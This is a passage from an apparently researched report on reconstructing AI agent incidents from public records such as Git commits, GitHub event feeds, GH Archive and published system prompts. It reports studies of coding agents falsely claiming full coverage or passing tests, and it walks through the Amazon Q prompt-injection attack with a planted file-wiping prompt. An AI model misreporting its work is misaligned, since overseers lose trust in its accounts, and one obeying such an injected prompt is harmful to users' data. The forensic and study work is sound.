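# Contemporaneous public records as evidence for reconstructing AI agent incidents

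## What a record made at the time can tell an investigator

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a website account, to take many steps without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it running. An incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or could have. An investigator reconstructing an incident can look for private records, above all the agent's own logs. There are often public records too, because agents that write software do much of their work on open platforms where every change and comment is dated. A contemporaneous record is one made during an event or soon after, rather than later from memory.

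Agents leave many such records. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated that by October 2025 between 15% and 20% of projects on GitHub, the most common code-hosting platform, had adopted coding agents to some extent. Three incidents from 2026 show how much these records can tell an investigator. The first, in February, involved matplotlib, a plotting library, and an agent using the name "MJ Rathbun"; the AI Incident Database covers it in *Incident 1373*. The other two happened in July: the UK AI Security Institute's GitHub incident, and the intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

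### An ordinary pull request

A coding agent is a loop, which Robbes and colleagues break into steps. A program sends the model a task. The model's reply may contain requests to use tools, for instance to search files or run a test. The program carries out these requests, sometimes asking the user's permission first, then adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop continues until the model's reply indicates that the task is done.

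Suppose Ana maintains a small public software library for handling dates, and a user reports that it accepts 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. Ana starts a coding agent on her laptop and types an instruction to fix this and leave everything else alone. The agent searches the code, edits a file and runs the tests. Then it makes a commit, a saved change in the version-control system Git, with a message, an author and dates. It pushes (uploads) the commit to GitHub and opens a pull request, which is a public proposal to merge a change into a project, with its discussion. The agent also writes the description, which ends with "all tests pass". Another contributor asks in a comment whether the year 2000 still works. The agent replies that it does and pushes a second commit with a test for that year. Ana merges the change.

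A stranger who opens the pull request a month later can read nearly all of this. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes tabs on the page for the conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks and the lines that changed. The transcript, which begins with Ana's instruction and logs the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, is private, so the stranger cannot read it.

Some vendors link their agents' commits or pull requests to session logs. Every commit from GitHub's cloud agent has included a permanent link to the full session log since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that anyone with access to the repository (the project's store of files and history) can see those sessions by default, and that users can archive but not delete them. Sessions that run on a user's own machine,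 as Ana's did, start out unshared, and the user can delete them. OpenAI's Codex has also put links to its logs in pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues found that the links led to a login page.

### Seven questions, and which of them leave public traces

An investigation has to find out what happened, in what order, at what time, through which account, by which system, on whose instruction, and why. People tend to conflate these questions. For example, "Ana's account posted a comment at 14:05" gives the event, the time and the account, but not which system posted the comment, on whose instruction, or why. Public records contain less evidence about the questions later in the list.

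| Question | What the public can usually read | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Changed lines, comments, pushes, merges, test results | Files the agent read but left alone; actions off the platform |
| In what order? | Each commit's link to the one before it; the pull request's timeline | The steps between two commits |
| At what time? | Commit dates; the platform's times for comments and pushes | Times of single tool calls |
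| Through which account? | The account name beside a push or comment | Network addresses and access tokens |
| By which system? | Signatures, bot accounts and branch names, if the agent leaves them | The model and version behind an unmarked change |
| On whose instruction? | The text of an issue that someone assigned to the agent; a co-author line | The prompt, and any later steering |
| Why? | Reasons that the agent or a person gave in public | The reasoning in the transcript |

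The easiest mistake is to assume that an account identifies a particular system. A login identifies an account, and an account can have more than one user. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a study covering 2.8 million pull requests by agents, treats the login alone as unreliable because some agents act under a generic bot account, others act under the human user's own login with a signature in the text, and some quote other agents' text, including the signature. The coding tool Aider has no central account. It adds a suffix to the developer's name, which *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses to trace 25,215 commits by 355 developers.

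Users can switch off every one of these marks in configuration files, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out. Robbes and colleagues also found instruction files that barred the agent from ever signing its commits. In more than 40% of the projects where they found some sign of a coding agent, they found none in the commits. Some of those projects may have stopped using the agent, or never really started. Still, the figure is high enough that an unsigned commit is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

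Instructions and reasons are even harder to recover from public records. A commit shows the result of an agent's work, but the prompt behind it is normally not public unless someone gave the agent a public issue to use as the prompt. In Ana's case, the bug report is public, but her instruction to leave everything else alone exists only in the transcript. If the agent had rewritten half the library, outsiders could not tell whether it had followed her wishes or gone against them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, make the general point that public data omit much of what an analysis of causes needs.

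### Four tests for any record

Public records differ a good deal in what they can bear. Four tests sort them:

1. Who set its date? A date that the author typed is a claim about time. A date from a machine outside the author's control is closer to a measurement.
2. Who could change it afterwards, and would the change be visible?
3. Would omissions show? Some records have a gap where an entry used to be, and others close up without a mark.
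4. Is it independent of the agent and its operator? Two records that both come from Ana's laptop amount to one witness.

The agent's first commit has two dates, one for the author, who wrote the change, and one for the committer, who last applied it, as Git's *Viewing the Commit History* explains. By default, both come from the machine where the commit is made. According to the manual page for Git's commit command, the user can supply either date through a setting, and the `--date` option overrides the author date. The user can also choose the names, and the manual notes that the name on a commit "has no effect on authentication".

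The commit date also doesn't reliably show whether a commit was changed later. Git's `--amend` option replaces the latest commit but keeps the original author's name and date unless the user asks for new ones, so code written on Friday can carry Tuesday's author date without anyone intending to deceive. If the agent amends before it pushes, the public never sees the earlier version or any sign that it existed. The date isn't independent either, because the agent and Ana control the machine between them. Commit dates still have some value, since most people have no reason to fake them, but an investigator who relies on one is trusting whoever ran Git.

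The time on the agent's comment is much better evidence, because GitHub's servers set it when the comment arrives and neither Ana nor the agent can choose it. The text is less secure, because anyone with write access to the repository can edit anyone's comment, according to GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*. Any reader can open the list of edits and see who made each one and when. But the comment's author, or anyone with write access, can erase the old wording from that list. The editor's name and the time of the edit remain, according to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*. So a reader may know that Ana changed a comment at 16:20 but have no way to learn its earlier wording.

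Deleting a comment on GitHub normally leaves a notice in the timeline, but ordinary readers can't see who deleted it. In *Issue and PR timelineItems query never returns CommentDeletedEvent's*, a thread on GitHub's user forum, developers concluded that the notice appeared in their queries only when someone other than the comment's author had deleted it. This is based on a few users' experience of one interface, and GitHub may have changed it since. If the pattern holds, an agent could delete its own comment without leaving a visible gap in the timeline. The opening description of a pull request is safer because users can edit it but not delete it.

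The comment's timestamp is independent evidence because it comes from GitHub, which had no part in the work. It establishes that a certain account had posted something by 14:05. The agent wrote the text itself, so the timestamp doesn't establish whether the text is true.

The remaining evidence is the agent's account of its own work, such as "all tests pass". GitHub records when the agent posted that sentence, but the tests ran earlier, if they ran at all, and the only evidence for them is the word of the agent under investigation. Such accounts are least reliable when the agent leaves something out, and there are now measurements of how unreliable they are.

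Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the transcript. They leniently counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the model, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage in its report, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. These failures are probably more common in long review jobs than in one-file fixes like Ana's, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to all agent work.

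Evidence from everyday use is similar, though the rate is lower. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the preceding records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. "Unfaithful" covers claims that went further than the records supported as well as claims that the records contradicted, so the share of reports with an outright falsehood is smaller. In one case, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them, which anyone could have confirmed from the changed lines, and announced that the tables would now exist in time. That claim was wrong, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server because the agent's routine discarded every instruction it received.

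*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), however, concludes that agents' pull request descriptions generally fit their code. On one measure of similarity in meaning between descriptions and edits, agents average 0.94 and people 0.93. This is reassuring about gross mismatches, which *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises as a worry because agents write descriptions without human oversight. But a similarity score measures whether a text and a piece of code concern the same thing, so it would hardly change if a description falsely claimed that all tests pass.

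The agent's statement that the tests passed is still good evidence of what it told people, which matters if someone merged the change because of it. To find out whether the tests did pass, an investigator can look at the automated checks, provided the project runs them on GitHub's machines.

### Why not just ask the people involved?

Courts have long argued about whether to trust documents or witnesses, and English commercial judges fairly firmly favour documents. The judge in *COPA v Wright* (copy hosted by 3willows) called it a commonplace that documents from the time are generally far more reliable than witnesses' oral evidence. The usual authority is Mr Justice Leggatt's 2013 judgment in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*. In a passage reproduced in Robert Sharp's *Evidence based on recollection* (2021), Leggatt wrote that we "believe our memories to be more faithful than they are". Litigation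 makes memory even less reliable. A witness drafts a statement, then rereads it months later along with other papers. The extract in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* describes memory coming to rest more and more on this later material and less on the original experience.

The same thing could happen to an operator who reads a week of press coverage before explaining what their agent did. The agent, by contrast, depends on records of what came before when it resumes work in a fresh context, as Yang and colleagues note. Its explanation a week later may therefore be a new reading of old files rather than a recollection.

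Not every judge accepts the *Gestmin* approach. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019) reports a clinical negligence case in which Judge Gore called it "fraught with danger", objecting that it states no legal principle and that Leggatt had heard no expert evidence on memory. Lord Justice Popplewell, who gave a lecture on the science of memory called *Judging Truth from Memory*, thinks that recollection has become undervalued and that human memory is remarkably accurate, according to Mondaq's *Fact finding in commercial dispute resolution*. These objections have some force for agent incidents. If the transcript is gone, Ana's memory may be the only evidence of what she told the agent to do. An investigator would be foolish to ignore it, but should check it wherever it mentions something that can be dated independently.

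A record made at the time doesn't fade as memory does, but it can be wrong from the start. *Jaffe v Greybull Capital* depended on what was said at a meeting some eight years earlier. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* recounts that the judge considered both witnesses patently honest, and that one had written a note within a day of the meeting. The law firm Wikborg Rein concludes from the case that a party can challenge the accuracy of such a note without accusing its writer of dishonesty. A day is long enough to misremember a conversation, and the writer may also have misheard it. Agents' reports go wrong even sooner. The inaccurate ones that Smyth and colleagues identified came at the end of the same run, while the tool results were still in the model's context.

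## Commit histories and the dates inside them

Anyone can copy a public project from GitHub with its full history, including the two commits that Ana's agent made. A stranger can use the copy to check the order of those commits without trusting Ana or GitHub, but can't use it to check their dates.

### What a commit contains

Git stores a project as a collection of objects and names each one by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the object's contents change. According to Git's documentation, the program computes the hash by putting a header with the object's type and size in front of the contents and running the result through SHA-1, a standard function that returns 40 characters. One kind of object holds the contents of a file. Another, called a tree, lists the names and hashes of the files in a folder. A commit contains the hash of one tree, so it identifies a snapshot of the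 whole project. GitHub finds the changed lines by comparing snapshots.

The agent's second commit, which added a test for the year 2000, might look like this:

| Field | Contents | Where the contents come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Hash of all the project's files, with the new test | Git computes it from the files |
| Parent | Hash of the first commit, which fixed the bug | Git copies it from the latest commit on the branch |
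| Author | Ana's name and email address; Tuesday 14:03, two hours ahead of UTC | Settings and clock on Ana's laptop |
| Committer | The same name, address and time | The same settings and clock |
| Message | "Add test for the year 2000" | The agent writes it |

Git hashes all these fields together and uses the result as the commit's name. If Ana later changed one letter of the message or moved the time by one second, she would create a different commit with a different hash.

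The author and committer lines differ when one person applies another's work. In projects that exchange changes by email, the author date may be the time in the email's header, according to *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of security fixes in open-source projects.

### Why the order is firmer than the dates

Git reads the time from the computer's clock, which may be wrong. *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014) reported commit dates as late as the 22nd century, though fewer than one in a thousand were obviously impossible. *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) discarded commits dated after the researchers had collected their data. Filters like this catch only obviously wrong dates, so they would miss the error from a clock that runs 40 minutes slow.

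Dates can also be false on purpose. Any program that can run commands on the machine, including the agent, can override them with `GIT_AUTHOR_DATE` and `GIT_COMMITTER_DATE`, which also accept a time zone, according to Git's *Date Formats*. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, by the programmer Simon Willison (April 2026), describes a harmless example. Anthropic publishes the system prompts (standing instructions) for its Claude chatbot on a web page. Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to turn that page into a Git history with "fake git commit dates" so that readers could browse the changes in order. He disclosed that the dates were fake, but nothing in the format would otherwise distinguish them from dates that came from a clock.

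Other people backdate commits for malicious reasons. *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, a presentation by McCarthy and Cohen, two investigators at the security company Wiz, lists backdated commits among the signs of a malicious account. They also use time zones to estimate where a user is. This is a reasonable lead, but a commit's time zone comes from the same machine as its date and is just as easy to set.

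The parent hash is much harder to fake. The agent's second commit contains the hash of the first, so the first must have existed when Git created the second. To reverse the order, someone would have to write the second commit first and then construct a different commit whose hash matched the one already inside it, which is not feasible in practice. The same reasoning applies to earlier commits. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* that if an investigator saved the hash of the latest commit last week and it still appears in the history today, every commit before it is also unchanged.

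Researchers who need a reliable sequence follow the parent links between commits. Two commits on unmerged branches have no fixed order, whatever their dates. *Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) used parent links because reversions and branches can scramble the chronology, and it did not compare commits on separate branches until a merge joined them.

Parent links establish only the order in which Git created the commits now in the history, and those commits may have replaced earlier ones. The links don't measure the time between commits. Someone could create a chain of 200 commits in one afternoon and spread their dates over two years. The links also don't establish the order in which anyone did the work, because an agent can edit ten files and then commit them in any sequence.

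### Rewriting a history

Suppose Ana notices a spelling mistake in the message of the agent's first commit and tells the agent to correct it. Git can't edit a commit without changing its hash, so it creates a new commit. The second commit contains the first commit's old hash, so Git has to replace the second commit too, even though its files and message are the same. Rapaport and colleagues call this a snowball effect, because every later commit also gets a new hash, even if there are a million of them.

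Ana could also rebase the agent's work, which means reapplying its commits on top of a different starting point, for example because another contributor has updated the main branch. During a rebase she can also combine, split or reorder commits. Git normally keeps the author dates and writes new committer dates. If a series of commits has author dates spread over three days but committer dates within the same few seconds, that is a fairly good sign of a rebase, usually an innocent one. However, the committer date is then no longer good evidence of when the change first reached that copy of the repository. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) examined how quickly copies of cryptocurrency projects adopted security fixes, but each rebase had overwritten the times of the earlier fixes.

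So far Ana has worked only on her laptop, and to replace commits that are already on GitHub, she needs a force push. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, explains that an ordinary push first checks that the new history continues the one on the server, and stops with an error if it doesn't. A force push skips that check and replaces the branch's history. GitHub's servers record the time of the push separately. The branch's list of commits doesn't show that a force push happened, but GitHub's activity view shows it, with the account responsible, to anyone who can read the repository.

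Force pushes aren't suspicious in themselves. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive copies of 111 million repositories in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and found rewritten histories in 1.22 million of them, about 1.1%. Pull request branches accounted for 37.57% of the alterations, since contributors often tidy their commits before a merge. Another 9.56% were on branches belonging to Renovate, a bot that updates software dependencies and rewrites its own proposed changes. Main branches, which other people expect to stay stable, accounted for 11.39%.

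The true totals are higher, because the method misses any commit that appeared and vanished between two visits by the archive. The study still gives investigators a rough sense of what is normal. A force push to an agent's open pull request is routine, but one to the main branch just after an incident deserves a closer look. In 13.3% of the 8.7 million directly altered commits, only details such as dates, names or messages had changed, most often the committer date. An ordinary amend or rebase would produce that pattern, so it isn't evidence of widespread backdating.

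### Where replaced commits survive

A force push removes a commit from the branch, but usually not from GitHub. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commit may remain in other people's clones (local copies) and forks (copies on GitHub under another account), in pull requests that refer to it, and on a page that anyone can open with the commit's hash. The references behind pull requests are read-only, so even a force push of the entire repository can't overwrite them.

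Forks make deletion harder still, because GitHub stores a project and its forks as one network with shared data. Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* describes creating a fork, adding a commit, deleting the fork and then opening the commit through the original project. Leon also found that after an owner deletes a project, its commits remain available through any surviving fork, including commits that the fork never copied.

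An investigator needs the hash, or its first few characters, to open such a commit. The hash may appear in a posted link or in an event archive, which is a third party's stored copy of GitHub's public event feed. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov used an event archive to find force pushes since 2020 that had removed commits without adding any. The commits were still on GitHub, and some contained working secrets, for which the affected companies paid $25,000 in rewards. Brizinov's impression was that GitHub keeps such commits forever, but GitHub doesn't promise that, so anyone who finds one should save a copy.

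Because a repository and its forks share storage, a commit from a stranger's fork can appear at an address that contains the original project's name, even if nobody on the project has accepted or seen it. GitHub displays a yellow banner on these pages, warning that the commit belongs to no branch of the repository and may come from a fork. A screenshot that crops out the banner could make an outsider's commit look like the project's own work.

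Some commits disappear for good. If Ana's agent amends a commit before pushing it, the earlier version exists only on her laptop, and it is gone once Git clears out unused objects or Ana deletes the folder. A commit on GitHub can disappear if the owner deletes the project and no fork exists. GitHub's support staff can also purge commits at an owner's request by removing the affected pull requests' references, deleting the stored data and clearing the cached pages. They do this only if the data is sensitive, replacing the exposed passwords or keys wouldn't be enough, and the owner has already dealt with any forks.

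Purging a repository's history doesn't remove clones on other people's computers or copies in Software Heritage, but an investigator can't count on finding such a copy. McCarthy and Cohen note that defenders, like attackers, often delete evidence. The person who cleans up after an agent may well be its operator, who is trying to limit the damage and isn't thinking about a later inquiry.

### What a signature adds

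Anyone can put another person's name and email address on a commit, and GitHub uses that address to choose which account to show beside the commit. OpenZiti, an open-source networking project, published a short command that amends a commit to give it a chosen author and no signature. A signature protects against this impersonation. The signer's software computes it from the commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that a person or program with access to the private key signed that exact commit, including its files, parent, message and dates.

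A valid signature doesn't show that a commit's date is true, because the software signs whatever date the commit contains. GitHub records a more reliable time. When it verifies the signature on a newly pushed commit, it marks the commit "Verified" and stores the time of the check in a record that nobody can edit, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. The commit must have existed by then, though it could be much older. This feature became generally available in December 2024 (GitHub, 2024). For commits that predate it, GitHub creates the record the next time it verifies the signature, so the stored time could be years after the push. Some other signing systems enter each signature in a transparency log, a public append-only log that records its own date.

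GitHub keeps the "Verified" mark on a commit even if the owner later revokes the key. This is sensible, because employees who change jobs would otherwise lose the marks on their old commits. But if a thief, or an agent that found the key on a disk, signed commits before the owner noticed, those commits also stay verified. An investigator has to find out separately when the owner lost control of the key.

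The mark doesn't show that a person was at the keyboard either. If Ana has set Git to sign every commit and her key needs no password or physical touch, the agent's commits carry her signature. When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, which shows that the change came through a logged-in session. Hutchings, a product director at GitHub, announced that the company had also turned on commit signing for all bots by default.

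A verified commit from a bot account is more informative than one from a person's account. GitHub marks a bot's commit as verified only if the request was authenticated as that bot and contained no custom author, committer or signature details. The mark therefore ties the commit to a particular automation account, but it doesn't show which model wrote the code or who asked for it.

A missing verification mark on a commit is weak evidence of anything. Most commits don't need a signature, and GitHub removes signatures when a maintainer chooses "rebase and merge", because it creates new commits and can't sign them without the author's private key. Tools that remove sensitive data often remove signatures too, even from commits made before the data was added. If a user has turned on "vigilant mode", which is off by default, GitHub labels their unsigned commits "Unverified" instead of leaving them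 unmarked.

### Configuration files and published prompts

A commit also preserves the settings and instructions that were in the project at the time. Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Suppose Ana's file included the line "never edit the calendar tables", and she deleted it the day after her agent edited them. The commit before the agent's change would still contain the line. That would be good evidence that the project had the rule and that someone later tried to remove it. It wouldn't establish that the agent had read the file. Ana might also have had a different version on her laptop that she never committed, or settings outside the project that overrode it.

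The connection is closer when the instructions are part of the agent's own program. OpenAI publishes the source code of its Codex coding agent, and Willison noted that version 0.128.0 included two prompt files that the program automatically inserts at the end of a turn. An investigator who knows which version an operator ran can read those prompts. But the operator may have modified the program, and the company's servers may add other instructions. In August 2025, Willison found signs that OpenAI's GPT-5 received a hidden prompt containing at least the current date, even when a developer supplied their own prompt.

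When the prompt is on a company's server, outsiders have to trust that the published text matches the one in use. A well-documented failure of that trust came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok was replying to posts on X rather than carrying out long tasks, so it wasn't an agent in the full sense, but the problem is the same for agents. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and then made the prompt public, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI's GitHub page lists the resulting repository, `grok-prompts`, which contains prompts for the chat assistant and for the bot on X.

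Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The full line included the condition "as long as they are well substantiated". On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic stereotypes, and xAI removed the line the same day. The date of the change is slightly uncertain. NPR placed it on Sunday, but an outside programmer quoted by Fortune (2025) said it happened on Monday. Perhaps one date refers to the published text and the other to its use on X.

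On 10 July, Willison made a "best guess" that the new line in the repository and another about media bias were to blame, but added a correction two days later because xAI had given a different account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement, which said that an update to "an upstream code path" had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions to find the cause and identified three lines, one of which told Grok to speak bluntly and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison checked the history of the published prompts and found that this sentence had never been in it.

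If xAI's account is right, the public history accurately recorded what the company had published but still led a careful reader to the wrong lines. Willison put part of the blame on xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand. The company's account is also open to some doubt, because forgotten code is a less embarrassing cause than an instruction xAI had just added on purpose, and outsiders can't repeat its experiments without the private code. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. on Monday is 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and NPR observed that Grok had apparently stopped giving text answers by Tuesday afternoon. This supports xAI's timing of the shutdown but not its explanation of the cause.

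The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to a prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. On this view, neither set of lines fully explains the model's behavior, because something in its training must have made it so easy to steer. A prompt repository contains no evidence about training.

Old prompts can be used in experiments. According to The Decoder, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts from different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with instructions from July it took a position. This is decent evidence that the published wording affected the answers. The test can't recreate the bot that ran on X on 8 July, because the sentence that xAI blamed isn't in any of the published prompts.

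## Event records kept by the hosting platform

The dates inside Ana's commits come from her laptop, but GitHub's servers record their own times. When the agent pushes a commit, opens the pull request or posts a comment, GitHub creates an event, a short record of the type of action, the account, the repository and the time to the second. If the agent had dated its commits to the previous week, the event would still show the actual day of the push.

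### What the event feed contains

GitHub publishes these events in a public feed that any program can read. GitHub's list of event types defines the time field, `created_at`, as the moment when something triggered the event. The rest of the record depends on the type. Ana's pull request would produce roughly these events:

| Action | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes its second commit | PushEvent | Branch name; hash of the latest commit before and after the push |
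| The agent opens the pull request | PullRequestEvent, "opened" | The pull request's number and, until October 2025, its description |
| The contributor asks about the year 2000 and the agent replies | Two IssueCommentEvents, "created" | The comment, and the discussion it belongs to |
| Ana merges the change | PullRequestEvent, "merged" | The pull request's number |
| Ana deletes the agent's branch | DeleteEvent | Branch name |
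| Someone edits or deletes a comment | None | |

The feed's main weakness is that it doesn't record when comments are edited or deleted. GitHub lists only one action for a comment, "created", and DeleteEvent covers only branches and tags (fixed labels for particular commits). An edit does appear in the comment's own edit history.

A comment event contains the comment as its author first posted it. Anyone who saved the event has the original wording, even if someone has since erased it from the edit history. The event also includes the issue that the comment belongs to, so an issue with many comments can leave a series of dated copies of its opening text. If two consecutive copies differ, someone changed the text between those two comments.

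The feed holds at most 300 events per timeline and nothing older than 30 days, according to GitHub's developer documentation. The age limit was 90 days until 30 January 2025 (GitHub, *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed*, 2024). Events can also appear late. The documentation still mentions delays of up to six hours, although GitHub (2025) promised that a redesign in October 2025 would make events available almost immediately. A late event should keep its original time, but someone who checks the feed an hour after an incident may get an incomplete list.

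### From an account name to a list of events

For anything older than a month, investigators mostly rely on GH Archive, an independent project that has saved the public feed in hourly files since 12 February 2011. Google hosts a copy in BigQuery, a service for searching very large tables, and updates it every hour. A user can search a single day for one account with four lines:

```
SELECT created_at, type, repo.name, payload
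FROM `githubarchive.day.20250713`
WHERE actor.login = 'lkmanka58'
ORDER BY created_at
```

The first line selects the columns, the second selects the table for 13 July 2025, the third keeps only one account's events, and the last sorts them by the time GitHub recorded. All times are in UTC.

The account in this example is from a real case in July 2025, when a hacker added a prompt to the Amazon Q extension, an AI coding assistant for the VS Code editor. The prompt told an AI agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon included it in a public release, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The commands probably wouldn't have worked. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said the attack had affected no customer resources, in a statement quoted in mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

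In Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury used GH Archive to work out the order of events. At 07:52:36 on 13 July, lkmanka58 opened an issue calling Amazon Q deceptive. Somebody later deleted the issue, but the archive still had its text. At 19:41:44, an Amazon automation account created a tag named "stability", which somebody also deleted later. A commit at 20:10:57 added the malicious prompt, and another at 20:30:24 changed the packaging script so the next release would include it. Amazon published that release, version 1.84.0, on 17 July at 20:29:22. A pull request removed the change to the script about 27 hours later, and a clean version followed early on 19 July.

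The four-line query would find the issue but probably not the push at 20:30:24. Bargury's timeline attributes that commit to lkmanka58, but Tessl's *GitHub Archive*, a copy of the instructions for an investigation tool, lists the account that pushed it as `aws-toolkit-automation`. The names can differ because the author's name is stored in the commit and the pusher's in the event. The commit's author date would not have helped either, because it matched the date on another developer's commit, as mbgsec (2025) observed. To find the push, an investigator has to search by repository instead of by account.

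Searching by name can also miss events, because the archive stores the name a repository had at the time and a rename splits its history. The database company ClickHouse moved its repository in 2019 and has to add the counts under both names to get its total stars, according to ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*. Events also contain numeric identifiers for the account and the repository, which are safer to search by.

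### The missing workflow events

An automation account normally acts through a workflow, a set of jobs that run automatically when something happens in a project. The push at 20:30:24 could therefore have come from a workflow that the hacker had manipulated, or from someone using the account's credentials directly. The tool that Tessl describes is part of RAPTOR, a set of AI agents for security investigations. According to the tool's instructions, the account had no workflow events between 20:25 and 20:35, but had 18 workflow runs that day, all between 20:48 and 21:02. The instructions present this gap as having "proved" a direct attack with a stolen token (a credential that lets a program act as an account).

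The gap doesn't prove this. The tool searches for the event type WorkflowRunEvent, which isn't on GitHub's list of public events. *Event types available on GHArchive* (jennynz, 2022), which listed the types in the archive, didn't include it either. A search for an event type the feed doesn't carry will find nothing, whatever happened at 20:30.

The 18 runs may have come from GitHub's separate list of workflow runs, the source of the 4.1 million run records in *GH-AWTrace* (2026). That would make the comparison more meaningful but not conclusive, because all 18 runs fell within 14 minutes and almost any other ten-minute period that day would also have been empty. The automation may also have run outside GitHub. AWS traced the token theft to CodeBuild, its own build service, and a legitimate job there might not appear as a GitHub workflow.

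The conclusion was right. AWS confirmed that the attacker had obtained a token with write access and used it to insert the prompt, as mbgsec reported. But AWS learned this from its own investigation, not from the gap in the public record.

The run records from 13 July 2025 have probably been deleted. *GH-AWTrace* reports that GitHub deleted run records after 400 days, so these would have expired around 17 August 2026. A public workflow's output logs last at most 90 days. According to the newsletter *Main Branch*, run records have followed the same retention setting as logs since 1 October 2026, with a default of 90 days. An investigator who needs either kind of record should save it within 90 days.

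The same case shows how easily people read too much into an empty search. The hacker told 404 Media that the attack began with a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access". Bargury searched for any activity by lkmanka58 in Amazon's repository that month and found none. Under RAPTOR's instructions, this result would count as disproof of the hacker's story. But the hacker could have used another account, or the archive could have missed the event, so Bargury seems right to have left the question open.

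Summaries of events also need checking. Tessl's text describes a 48-hour window between the creation and deletion of the "stability" tag, but the times printed just above are about twelve and a half hours apart. Bargury's timeline puts the tag "an hour" after an earlier commit, although the two timestamps differ by 15 minutes.

### Is GH Archive tamper-proof?

RAPTOR calls GH Archive "tamper-proof" and "immutable", and tells users to treat it as their ground truth. This is partly fair, because Ana can delete her comment, branch or whole repository, but not the archive's copy of the events. In the Amazon case, the lkmanka58 account and its repositories disappeared within days, and mbgsec still found three push events to one of the deleted repositories. Only the events survived, though, and Bargury knew what the code did because he had happened to read it the day before it vanished.

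GitHub doesn't sign the events, and GH Archive doesn't link its files with hashes as Git does with commits. Whoever controls the stored files could change a line, and a reader with only the current version couldn't tell. There is no sign that anyone has done so, and neither GH Archive nor Google has an obvious motive. An investigator can check for later changes by comparing the current file with an older download or with ClickHouse's copy of 11.1 billion events. These copies have the same gaps as the original because they all come from it.

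Missing events are a much bigger problem than tampering. In a thread that lukaszgryglicki opened on GH Archive's issue tracker, another user explained one cause in 2024. GitHub's feed returned up to 300 recent events in three pages of 100, but the archive's program read only the first page before GitHub replaced all three. On a busy platform, this loses events without leaving any record of the loss.

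Coverage then became far worse. According to ClickHouse, the archive has contained almost nothing but push events since the middle of 2025, and its counts of issues, pull requests and comments are far too low. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured the shortfall by collecting every public issue and pull request directly from GitHub between June and September 2026, about 95 million. For August, GH Archive held roughly 2% of the issues in this collection. A search for an issue from that month would probably find nothing even if the issue had existed, so RAPTOR's rule that "no results" means "claim disproven" is wrong for such data.

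Push events, unlike comments, can be checked against each other for gaps. Each one contains the branch's latest commit before and after the push, so the "after" of one push should match the "before" of the next. If the archive has a push from commit A to commit B, followed by one from C to D, something moved the branch from B to C in between. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) uses push events in a related way, to tell whether a commit is missing from World of Code, a large mirror of public projects, because it never reached the mirror or because someone had rewritten the project's history.

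### What GitHub removed in October 2025

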